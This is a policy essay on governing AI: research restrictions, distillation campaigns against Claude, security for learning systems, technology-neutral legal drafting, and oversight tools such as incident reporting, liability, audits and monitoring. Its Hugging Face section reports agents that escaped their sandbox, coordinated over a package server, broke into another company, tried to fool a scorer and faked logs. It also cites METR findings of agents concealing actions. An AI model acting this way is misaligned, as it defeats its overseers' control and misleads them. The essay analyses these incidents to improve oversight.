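One objection to restricting AI research is that science depends on publication, which lets people check and build on each other's work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that the restriction might have to be fairly broad within AI. They note that governments already restrict nuclear and chemical weapons research, and that the United States limits what scientists may publish about nuclear technology. But inspectors can also track the uranium or plutonium that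 a nuclear weapon requires, whereas they would have little to track except people if an AI method ran on sixteen chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will mostly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon.

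They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Even if they did, the number of people to watch could be much larger than estimated, because the estimate covers people who can advance today's AI. Someone outside that group, perhaps a neuroscientist, might make the discovery that Byrnes expects. The draft article covers other paradigms, but elsewhere Scher and colleagues suggest adding them only once they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that the new method will look unimportant until almost the end, adding it then would be too late. The treaty would therefore work better against steady improvements to language models than against an unexpected new method.

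### Capability that leaves through the answers

Even if a company keeps its weights and methods safe, others can copy part of what its model can do by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models but object when competitors distil them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million of the exchanges went to MiniMax. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time.

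In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further, accusing those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of making distillation the core of their AI strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

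Training on such a collection takes little compute. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 16 billion tokens. Training the 100-billion-weight model from earlier examples on them once would take about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The developer would need a fairly good model to start with, though. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

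The accusations come from competitors and from a government in a trade dispute with China, and nobody has published the server logs that would let outsiders check the claims. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Distillation isn't illegal, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique, though using fraudulent accounts breaks the American companies' terms of service. The best independent evidence is a Reuters review, published in The Straits Times, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The documents show Chinese companies and universities using American models' answers to train their own, but they don't confirm the scale of the covert campaigns.

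Providers can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the data collected from Claude by 90 to 99%. The company claims that these safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A 90 to 99% reduction would have cut February's 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The lower figure is close to the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

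One company's safeguards may also push distillers towards another company's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation Attacks* cites anonymous sources who claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. No public evidence confirms this claim. OpenAI had already reported a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of that campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

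The main safety worry is that a distilled model may have the original's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic cites Z.ai, which it says distilled the hacking abilities of American models while developing its open-weight GLM-5.3.

### Experience spread over many places

If a system learns from use, some of what makes it valuable isn't in the file its developer first released. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where an agent's experience can be stored, and a thief could do different things with each.

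| Where the experience is | Would it work with a different model? | Can the owner find and delete one lesson? |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the current session | Yes | Yes |
| Saved internal states of the model | Hardly ever | With difficulty |
| External notes and records | Yes | Usually, but it gets harder as they accumulate |
| Changed weights or an added component | Rarely | With great difficulty |

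Notes are the easiest of these to misuse, because any capable model could read them. An agent that wrote 10,000 words of notes a day would have about 22 megabytes after a year, which a thief could copy out in 22 seconds under the one-megabyte-per-second limit. An added component with 1% of the example model's weights would be about 2 gigabytes and take about half an hour to copy out. It would normally be useless without the model it was trained on. That protects a provider whose main weights are secret, but not a company that has adapted an open model, because the thief can download the open model.

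With hosted learning, the provider has to secure all of this. RAND advises companies to keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That would be harder with a separate version for each of 10,000 customers and a checkpoint saved every day, though all of them could still stay in the provider's data centres. Separate versions also limit the damage from theft, because someone who stole one customer's added component would get only what the model had learned from that customer.

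Responsibility is less clear when businesses adapt open models themselves. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, the start-up that retrains customers' models on feedback from work, has 18 employees and that its customers include Nvidia and Rogo, which uses it to value businesses. SL2 already calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times, which a company of that size might struggle to provide. The state laws for frontier developers probably don't cover Trajectory.

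Most of these models will learn things that matter only to their owners, such as how a law firm reviews contracts. But a model that had spent a year finding software flaws or helping a pharmaceutical laboratory would have learned things that matter to other people too. A sensible security rule would therefore depend on what each copy can do, so somebody would have to keep testing it.

A stolen copy also falls behind the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year frontier training compute grows about fivefold and better algorithms make each operation about three times as productive. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year, so a model stolen today would have about a fifteenth of the frontier's effective compute in a year. Companies that distil models seem to care about this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax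 redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

If a model learns from use, a stolen copy could become outdated sooner, because the original would keep learning from millions of people. But Cursor's loop produced gains of only a few per cent, so for now a thief would lose much more by missing the next major release. A thief who also had the learning method could let the copy learn from its own users.

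When a copy falls behind the original, this protects the owner's commercial lead much better than it protects the public. A copy that could help someone make a biological weapon in January could still do so in December, even if the original had improved greatly by then. With local learning, the original weights are already public, and only the owner of each copy can protect what that copy has learned since.

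## Should rules name the technology they regulate?

Many AI rules depend on features of today's models, such as the FLOP used in training, a single file of weights or a release date. Lawmakers could instead regulate purposes and effects without specifying how the technology works, which lawyers call technology-neutral drafting. Lawyers have argued about this approach for decades, mostly over telephones, electronic signatures and the internet.

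### How far neutral wording can go

Reed (2007) points out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people use the phrase "technology neutrality" in several senses. A rule can treat today's technologies alike, or it can aim to keep working when new ones arrive. Bennett Moses (2007) argues in *Recurring Dilemmas* that careful wording can usually achieve equal treatment but can't guarantee that a rule will survive future inventions.

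She imagines a law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. Such a law would shut out any other brake that worked equally well, so the lawmaker could instead require every car to stop from a certain speed within a certain distance on a wet road. But if somebody then invented a car that stopped slowly but bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, that car would be safe and still break the law. The lawmaker could keep making the goal more general, but would end up with something like a duty to preserve human life. New inventions would not make that duty obsolete, but it would give car makers no guidance on how to design a car.

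Lawmakers can choose among the same levels of generality for AI rules. A compute threshold is like the rule about anti-lock brakes, and a test for dangerous abilities is like the rule about stopping distance. A general duty not to cause a catastrophe would never go out of date, but a developer couldn't tell from it which tests to run.

New technology can make even ordinary words ambiguous. Bennett Moses notes that a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to wonder what "mother" meant, because one woman couldn't yet carry another's genetic child. Favaretto Salvador (2026) classes this sort of obsolescence as a legal failure caused by unanticipated change, and cites the paternity test, which undermined California's legal presumptions about who a child's father was. "Release" and "training" may also become ambiguous if training no longer happens before release.

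Neutral wording creates uncertainty about how to comply. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), small companies in particular may have to guess which technology will satisfy a rule that states only a result. Some regulators therefore add examples of technologies that would pass. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argues that laws should be neutral enough to last but specific enough that people can tell what they require. He recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically.

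Some legal scholars would rely much more on old, general law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to govern a new technology risk losing the durability of principles such as liability for harm and freedom of contract. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, similarly wants lawmakers to check whether existing law is adequate before they write more. General law would apply to a system that learns, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible for what it had learned, the difficulty in Wilf-Townsend's case of the insurance agent. Liability also does little to prevent a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

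### Making lawmakers look again

Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, defends technology-specific wording in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He writes about government surveillance, where American officials had persuaded Congress to replace specific terms with neutral ones. For example, a law on devices that record the numbers dialled on a telephone line came to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information".

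Ohm's main objection is that a technology-neutral law can expand to cover new technologies without lawmakers deciding that it should. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap. It was worried about digital telephone networks and heard evidence almost entirely about them, but it wrote the law in neutral terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband internet and internet telephone services, despite protests from libraries and universities, and a court upheld the decision.

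A law that names a technology stops applying when people switch to a new one. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and considers it better than an expiry date because it takes effect when circumstances have changed. Officials who want to use the new technology have to go back to Congress, which then has to study it. Until Congress acts, technology-neutral background rules apply. For surveillance, the main one is the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

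His argument applies only partly to AI. When a surveillance law goes out of date, the officials it hampers have a strong reason to ask for a new one. The US government did so after international calls moved from satellites to fibre-optic cables, which the law treated more strictly, and Congress changed the law in 2007 and 2008. When an AI law goes out of date, it stops restricting the companies it was meant to regulate, so they have no reason to complain. The public has a reason to ask for a new law but may not know that the technology has changed. The background rules for AI are also weaker, since they are mostly liability after harm has occurred.

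Ohm's point about evidence does apply to AI. A legislature that had studied only chatbots might give a regulator power over every kind of machine-learning system, including some that nobody had considered. But Ohm warns against making specificity a principle, and wants lawmakers to study the technology before deciding whether a rule should name it.

### How the EU and California would classify a small learner

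The AI Act and California's SB 53 mix the two styles, and a hypothetical system shows where the difference matters. Suppose a company trains a system with 10²² FLOP by letting it act in simulated workplaces and rewarding success. The training uses no self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, as a language model does when it predicts the next word of a text. At release, the system can handle some office tasks. It then keeps learning on the company's servers, and after a year it writes software and plans laboratory work as well as the best language models.

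| Legal category | Main test | At release | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (EU) | Works out from its input how to produce outputs, with some autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Displays significant generality and does a wide range of tasks competently | Probably not | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Abilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes, if someone establishes it |
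| Foundation model (California) | Trained on a broad data set, designed for generality, adaptable to many tasks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Frontier model (California) | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No |

The EU's definition of an AI system is the most neutral. It covers machine-based systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so frozen and learning systems both qualify. But meeting the definition alone brings few duties. Most depend on what people use the system for, so once the high-risk rules apply, the company would face them if it sold the learner for ranking job applicants.

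The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, "including where" its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) treats the category as essentially meaning models pre-trained in that way. But "including" introduces an example, so a model trained by other means can qualify if it is general enough. The revoked US executive order was narrower, covering models that "generally" used self-supervision and had at least tens of billions of weights. A company whose model lacked either feature could have argued that the order didn't apply.

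The European Commission's guidelines add a number, and it has an odd effect. The learner starts at a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP at which a model that produces language normally counts as general-purpose. Suppose it has 100 billion weights and trains on 10 billion tokens a day, like the hosted model in an earlier example. It then adds 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If the Commission counts that learning, the total reaches 10²³ in

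(10²³ − 10²²) ÷ (6 × 10²¹) = 15 days,

whether or not the system has learned anything important. It would take about four and a half years to reach 10²⁵ and 46 years to reach 10²⁶.

Once the learner counts as general-purpose, the company must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summary requirement suits a model trained on books and websites, but it is hard to say what the summary should contain when the training consisted of simulated office work, followed by a year of customers' requests.

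The stricter duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The learner could meet that condition on its abilities alone, and the company would then have to notify the Commission and take on the testing and reporting duties described earlier. But nothing would mark the day the learner caught up with the most advanced models, so the company would have to test it often enough to notice.

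The company would have no duties under California's SB 53, because the learner used a ten-thousandth of the computation that makes a foundation model a frontier model. Whether the learner is a foundation model at all is debatable, since a stream of simulated experience may not be a "broad data set", but the answer would not change the company's duties. California's definition depends on how the developer "trained" and "designed" the model, while the EU's depends on the abilities the model "displays", which can change during use.

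If the same learner ran on users' own hardware, the EU's advantage would mostly disappear, because the company would have sold a system with limited abilities and nobody would have placed the capable version on the market. One user's copy, at the 10¹⁸ FLOP a day assumed earlier, would take about nine years to reach the one-third threshold that makes a modifier the provider of a new model.

### Combining neutral duties with specific triggers

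The EU's rule on systemic risk has a technology-neutral condition, with a compute threshold as a shortcut for deciding which models meet it. California wrote its threshold into the definition. If a discovery made compute thresholds useless, the EU would lose its shortcut but keep the condition, while California would have nothing left to apply to the new models. The EU's condition would be slower to enforce, though, because somebody would have to test each model instead of adding up its FLOP.

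Lawmakers can also plan for the numbers to change. Bennett Moses suggests that a legislature set a fairly general goal and leave the details to an agency, which can update a rule faster. She also expected American courts to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. An American agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of AI would now have less protection in court, so the law needs to give the agency explicit power to update the rule.

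| Way of updating | Example | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency changes a number | The Commission's power over the 10²⁵ threshold | None known |
| An agency designates a single model | The Commission's power over models below the threshold | None known |
| Periodic review | Yearly advice from California's Department of Technology | First report due by January 2027 |
| New legislation | The EU's ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | Adopted in 2026 |
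| Sunset clause | Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Several renewals, then no agreement by the April 2026 deadline |

The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object, normally within three months. That process would be fast enough for gradual progress, but not for a sudden thousandfold gain.

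**Designating single models** is the only method in the table that could bring the invented learner under the stricter duties without changing the rules for anyone else. The Act's criteria for such a decision include how readily a model learns new tasks and how autonomous it is, so the learner would be an obvious candidate. The Commission used a similar power in April 2024, when it brought Apple's iPadOS under the EU's Digital Markets Act although the product didn't meet that law's numerical thresholds. That decision followed an investigation of nearly eight months, and one that long would be a problem with a system that changes every day.

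Periodic review ensures that someone looks at the rules on schedule, but California's review produces only recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, puts more pressure on lawmakers than a review, but it can force a debate without producing a decision. Congress worried that it had acted in haste when it changed surveillance law in 2007, so it gave the change only six months. In 2008 it passed a replacement that had largely the same effect. The replacement created Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications and also has an expiry date. *Time to Make a Deal Ending the Surveillance Stalemate*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how renewal became a fight between members of Congress who wanted new warrant requirements and a White House that wanted no changes.

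If an AI law had an ordinary sunset clause, its opponents could end it just by blocking agreement on a renewal. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting only the number expire. If the EU's 10²⁵ figure lapsed after three years and the neutral condition stayed, every provider of a general-purpose model would have to work out whether its model matched the frontier. Companies would probably prefer a clear threshold, so they would press for a new one. Ohm's mechanism would then work for AI, because the regulated companies would be asking lawmakers to look again. Until lawmakers set a new threshold, the uncertainty would be harder on small companies than on large ones.

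### What the EU has done with its flexibility

The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a set of risk-based rules for specific uses of AI. That is a fair description of the high-risk rules, which are largely technology-neutral. For example, a rule about software that ranks job applicants applies whatever method the software uses. The description fits the duties for general-purpose models less well, because those depend on what a model can do and, in practice, on its training compute.

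The Act's record so far is only modest evidence that it is flexible. The 2026 amendments, which added a ninth banned practice, AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. The EU can therefore legislate fairly quickly when a harm is obvious and widely condemned, but a more efficient training method would not at first be an obvious harm or widely condemned. The Commission has its own updating powers, made for technical changes of that kind, but it hasn't visibly used them.

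Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she wouldn't necessarily welcome a stricter or more adaptable threshold. But the postponement she describes also means that the most technology-neutral part of the Act won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows whether regulators and companies can work with it.

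### Counting an agent's steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes regulating AI agents based on how many actions they take in a row without human intervention, regardless of how developers built them. His main concern is agents that could cause human extinction by planning far ahead.

He considered counting inference compute instead, but sees several problems. Many copies of an agent can work on the same problem in parallel. An agent can also store the result of one long calculation and use it in the next, which makes it unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent can use what it has worked out to change its own weights, which turns inference into training.

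His alternative starts from the idea that single actions are fairly safe, because developers can identify and remove harmful ones. A few actions together are not much worse, but nobody can be sure about a sequence of thousands or millions chosen to achieve a goal. In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take *T* actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. Regulators wouldn't need to observe the state of the world, which earlier safety methods required, because the agent's own actions are easy to record.

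This rule would cover the invented learner from its first day. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the learner was a general-purpose model or how much compute had gone into it. The rule would also cover a small team's cheaply trained agent, but the regulator could enforce it only if it knew about the agent.

Gathering the experience would be difficult, though. By the same arithmetic as for simulated copies, a developer would need about three million harmless runs to be 95% confident that fewer than one sequence in a million ends in disaster. A popular service might collect that many within days, but its users and everyone else would bear the risk. Osogami would also accept sequences that closely resemble ones with a safe record, which would reduce the number of trials, but someone would have to define how close is close enough.

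Counting actions is also harder than it looks. An agent that can write software could, in one action, start a program that runs for a month. A person who approves every hundredth step without reading it would restart the count without adding any safety. Regulators would need to define an action by what it can cause, which would bring back some of the vagueness the count was meant to remove.

Learning after release weakens the rule further. Osogami assumes that the possible actions are known when developers build the agent, but a system that learns to use new tools gains new actions. Its record of safe behavior would also come from an earlier version. A provider that hosts the system could shorten the permitted sequence after each large update and lengthen it again as evidence built up. If the system runs on a user's own computer, the user could switch the counter off.

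## Which tools work whatever the architecture?

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions applies to any agent, however its developer built it. Some much older tools of law and security have the same advantage. A tool is independent of the architecture if it meets two conditions:

- The people who use it don't need to know how a developer trained the system, how large the system is or whether it is still changing.
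- It is clear who has to act and what signal tells them to.

A compute threshold fails the first condition, and a general duty not to cause a catastrophe fails the second. Seven kinds of tool can meet both.

| Tool | Who acts | Signal | Law or scheme in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The developer or the victim | Harm, or a near miss | California's SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee | A danger that the company ignores or hides | SB 53 |
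| Liability and insurance | The injured person, a court, an insurer | Damage | EU Product Liability Directive |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Outside experts | What they find inside the company | METR's review of four companies |
| Inspection and withdrawal | A regulator | An alert or a complaint | EU AI Act |
| Monitoring after release | Whoever runs the system | Unusual actions by the system | EU AI Act |
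| Societal resilience (defences that protect people whatever attacks them) | Owners of likely targets | An attack or a known weakness | EU Cyber Resilience Act |

A law can tie a tool to one technology even if the tool would work for any architecture. Developers could report incidents involving any AI system, but California requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What happened at Hugging Face

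The best evidence on these tools comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it without all the safeguards of its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents got round both limits through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used Artifactory as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

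Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security system uses language models to separate unusual patterns from routine activity, and several signals together revealed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company shut the agents out and told law enforcement. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model had attacked it.

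OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials started the investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team had seen an agent using a message board and the internet as early as late May. When the agents overloaded Artifactory in early July, the managers who dealt with the failure didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

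No American law made OpenAI disclose any of this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. Rules that apply at release had no effect, because most of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Compute thresholds, export controls and weight security also played no part, and there is no public sign that a whistleblower or an auditor did. The attack even began during a test for dangerous abilities. The victim's own detection worked, as did the voluntary disclosure by both companies that followed.

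OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and Greenblatt, who disputes Byrnes's forecast of a sudden discovery, is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access METR considers necessary for such work, and the investigators got only part of it:

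| Access that METR wants | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Use of every model involved | Not the main one, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI's safeguards were also out of scope, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the records of their own actions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought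 the method would fail completely against a truly dangerous system. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the first data was inadequate.

Much of what outside investigators learned about the agents' motives came from reasoning the agents wrote out in words. A different kind of system might leave only its actions to study. Outsiders could still investigate it, but they would explain less of its behavior.

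### Reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting lets an authority learn what went wrong, warn others and see which risks are real. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers also inform each other and that independent experts receive the key facts. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

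The Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the definition as mainly covering catastrophic harm, and stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. Senator Scott Wiener's office had described the bill more broadly, as covering major cyberattacks and loss of control.

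In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It apparently wouldn't cover what the agents did on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, because no outsider was involved. Outsiders are least likely to discover incidents confined to the developer's own network, so developers should probably have to watch for those too.

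A reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. A company that monitored its agents less closely might never have discovered the incident, and so might never have faced a deadline.

Whistleblower protection covers cases where a company knows about a danger and says nothing. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, at companies such as Google and OpenAI (CalMatters, 2025). It also requires developers to maintain internal reporting channels (McGuireWoods, 2025). An employee can see that a manager has ignored a warning without knowing anything about training compute. But this protection leaves out people in other jobs, who may be the first to notice something odd. Most of the frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a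 Federal Framework* include whistleblower protection, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

### Making developers pay

Liability makes whoever caused harm pay for it, which gives developers a reason to be careful. A court looks at the damage and at what the developer did, so it doesn't need a definition of a frontier model. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can also demand safeguards before it sells a policy.

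The EU's new Product Liability Directive suits learning systems unusually well. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. But only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, and it exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The EU dropped a separate AI liability proposal, according to TRENDS's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*. California made a similar choice. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers liable for harm, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* (2025). Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that SB 53 traded its liability provisions away.

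Liability deters only people who have something to lose:

expected payment = chance of harm × the smaller of the damage and the developer's assets

Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A company worth $10 billion could pay for all of it, so its expected payment is $1 million, and it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. A team with $5 million could pay no more than that, so its expected payment is only $5,000.

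Compulsory insurance could close this gap. American law already requires operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. An insurer covering the small team's full $1 billion would have to charge at least $1 million or refuse, and either would stop many such releases. But nobody knows the real chance of a catastrophe, so insurers would be guessing at the price. Somebody would also have to know that the team exists to check that it has a policy.

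### Outsiders inside the company

An auditor checks at intervals whether a company does what it claims to do, and an embedded evaluator checks continuously from inside the company. Amodei promised in September that outside teams at Anthropic would get badges, laptops and nearly the same permissions as its own risk staff, and could publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but its audits won't begin until 2028.

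For now, the working examples are voluntary. METR's review, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by faking results or concealing what they had done. That is more than any legal duty has revealed so far, but companies that agree to one review can refuse the next.

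Every outside team with deep access gives thieves another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its keys to an AI company's models through a researcher's personal server. METR noticed a sudden rise in use, cancelled the researcher's access and informed the company. It found no wider breach.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers depend on what a model can do and the risk it poses, so they would still apply after a change of method. They cover models on the market, though, and OpenAI's research model wasn't on it. The Commission's procedure for cases about AI systems, as opposed to models, was still a draft in November. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office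 Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports much of the draft but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Inspectors often depend on such tips to know where to look.

### Watching the system and protecting the target

Monitoring after release means whoever runs a system watches what it does and intervenes when something looks wrong. The AI Act requires it for the most capable general-purpose models, but elsewhere the practice is patchy. TRENDS cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they used for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small companies did.

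Whether a monitor would survive a new architecture depends on what it watches. OpenAI claims that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim is probably somewhat generous, because the company has refined its monitoring with hindsight. More importantly, these monitors need a system that reasons in readable text, and a brain-like system of the kind Byrnes expects might not. Hugging Face detected the intruder from what it did to the company's servers, without anyone knowing what the intruder was. Measuring drift from an approved version also works for any architecture, but only for the party that runs the tests.

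OpenAI has since added a rule that meets both conditions of the test. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Resilience measures protect potential targets instead of restricting the AI. OpenAI (2026) told the maker of Artifactory about the flaws its agents had found, so the maker can fix them for every other company that uses the program. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting it. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already do this voluntarily. The screening works the same way whether the customer got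 the idea from a language model, a different kind of AI or a textbook.

### The three cases

| Tool | Cheap training | Hosted learning | Local learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers report only if the law covers them, but victims can | Works if the provider saves the version that caused the incident | Victims can report, but the developer sees nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | Works in companies, rarely in a team of five | Works | Covers only the original developer's staff |
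| Liability and insurance | Fails against a team without money | Works well, since the provider controls the learning | Unclear whether the user or the developer should pay |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Miss unknown developers | Work if they are frequent or permanent | End when the developer releases the weights |
| Inspection and withdrawal | Work once a regulator finds the developer | Work, since the provider can switch the system off | Can stop further distribution but not recall copies |
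| Monitoring after release | Works if the developer chooses to do it | Works, with regular recalibration | Depends on the user |
| Resilience | Works | Works | Works |

Nearly every tool is easiest to apply to hosted learning, because a known company runs the system and keeps the records. But for these systems, incident rules should also require the provider to save the current checkpoint at once. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model. If a provider waited a week to do this with a system that keeps learning, it would preserve a different system from the one that caused the harm.

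In the other two cases, the tools that depend on a developer's cooperation weaken together. Only resilience and reports from victims still work when nobody knows who built or runs the system.

### Objections

Most of these tools, such as reports and lawsuits, come after the harm, which is too late if a catastrophe leaves few survivors to learn from it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

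Reporting works better if it includes near misses. Agents left the first note on OpenAI's Artifactory on 12 May, 60 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and an OpenAI team saw some of the activity within weeks. A duty to report loss of control, even when no one has been injured, could have brought in outsiders during that time. Reporting near misses doesn't help with a danger that gives no early signs. For an engineered pandemic, screening DNA orders and testing models before release would help more than any reporting rule.

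AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that audits, reports and embedded evaluators ignore the engineering that failed. OpenAI had switched safeguards off and relied on a flawed sandbox, and none of the proposed rules specifies how to build a better one. The paper also objects that the paperwork favours large companies, which can afford it. That is fair, and it is a reason to exempt harmless small developers. The engineering objection is weaker, because a rule that prescribed a sandbox design would soon go out of date, and liability can penalise bad engineering without prescribing a design. But the threat of liability is mostly theoretical until a company has to pay for a containment failure.

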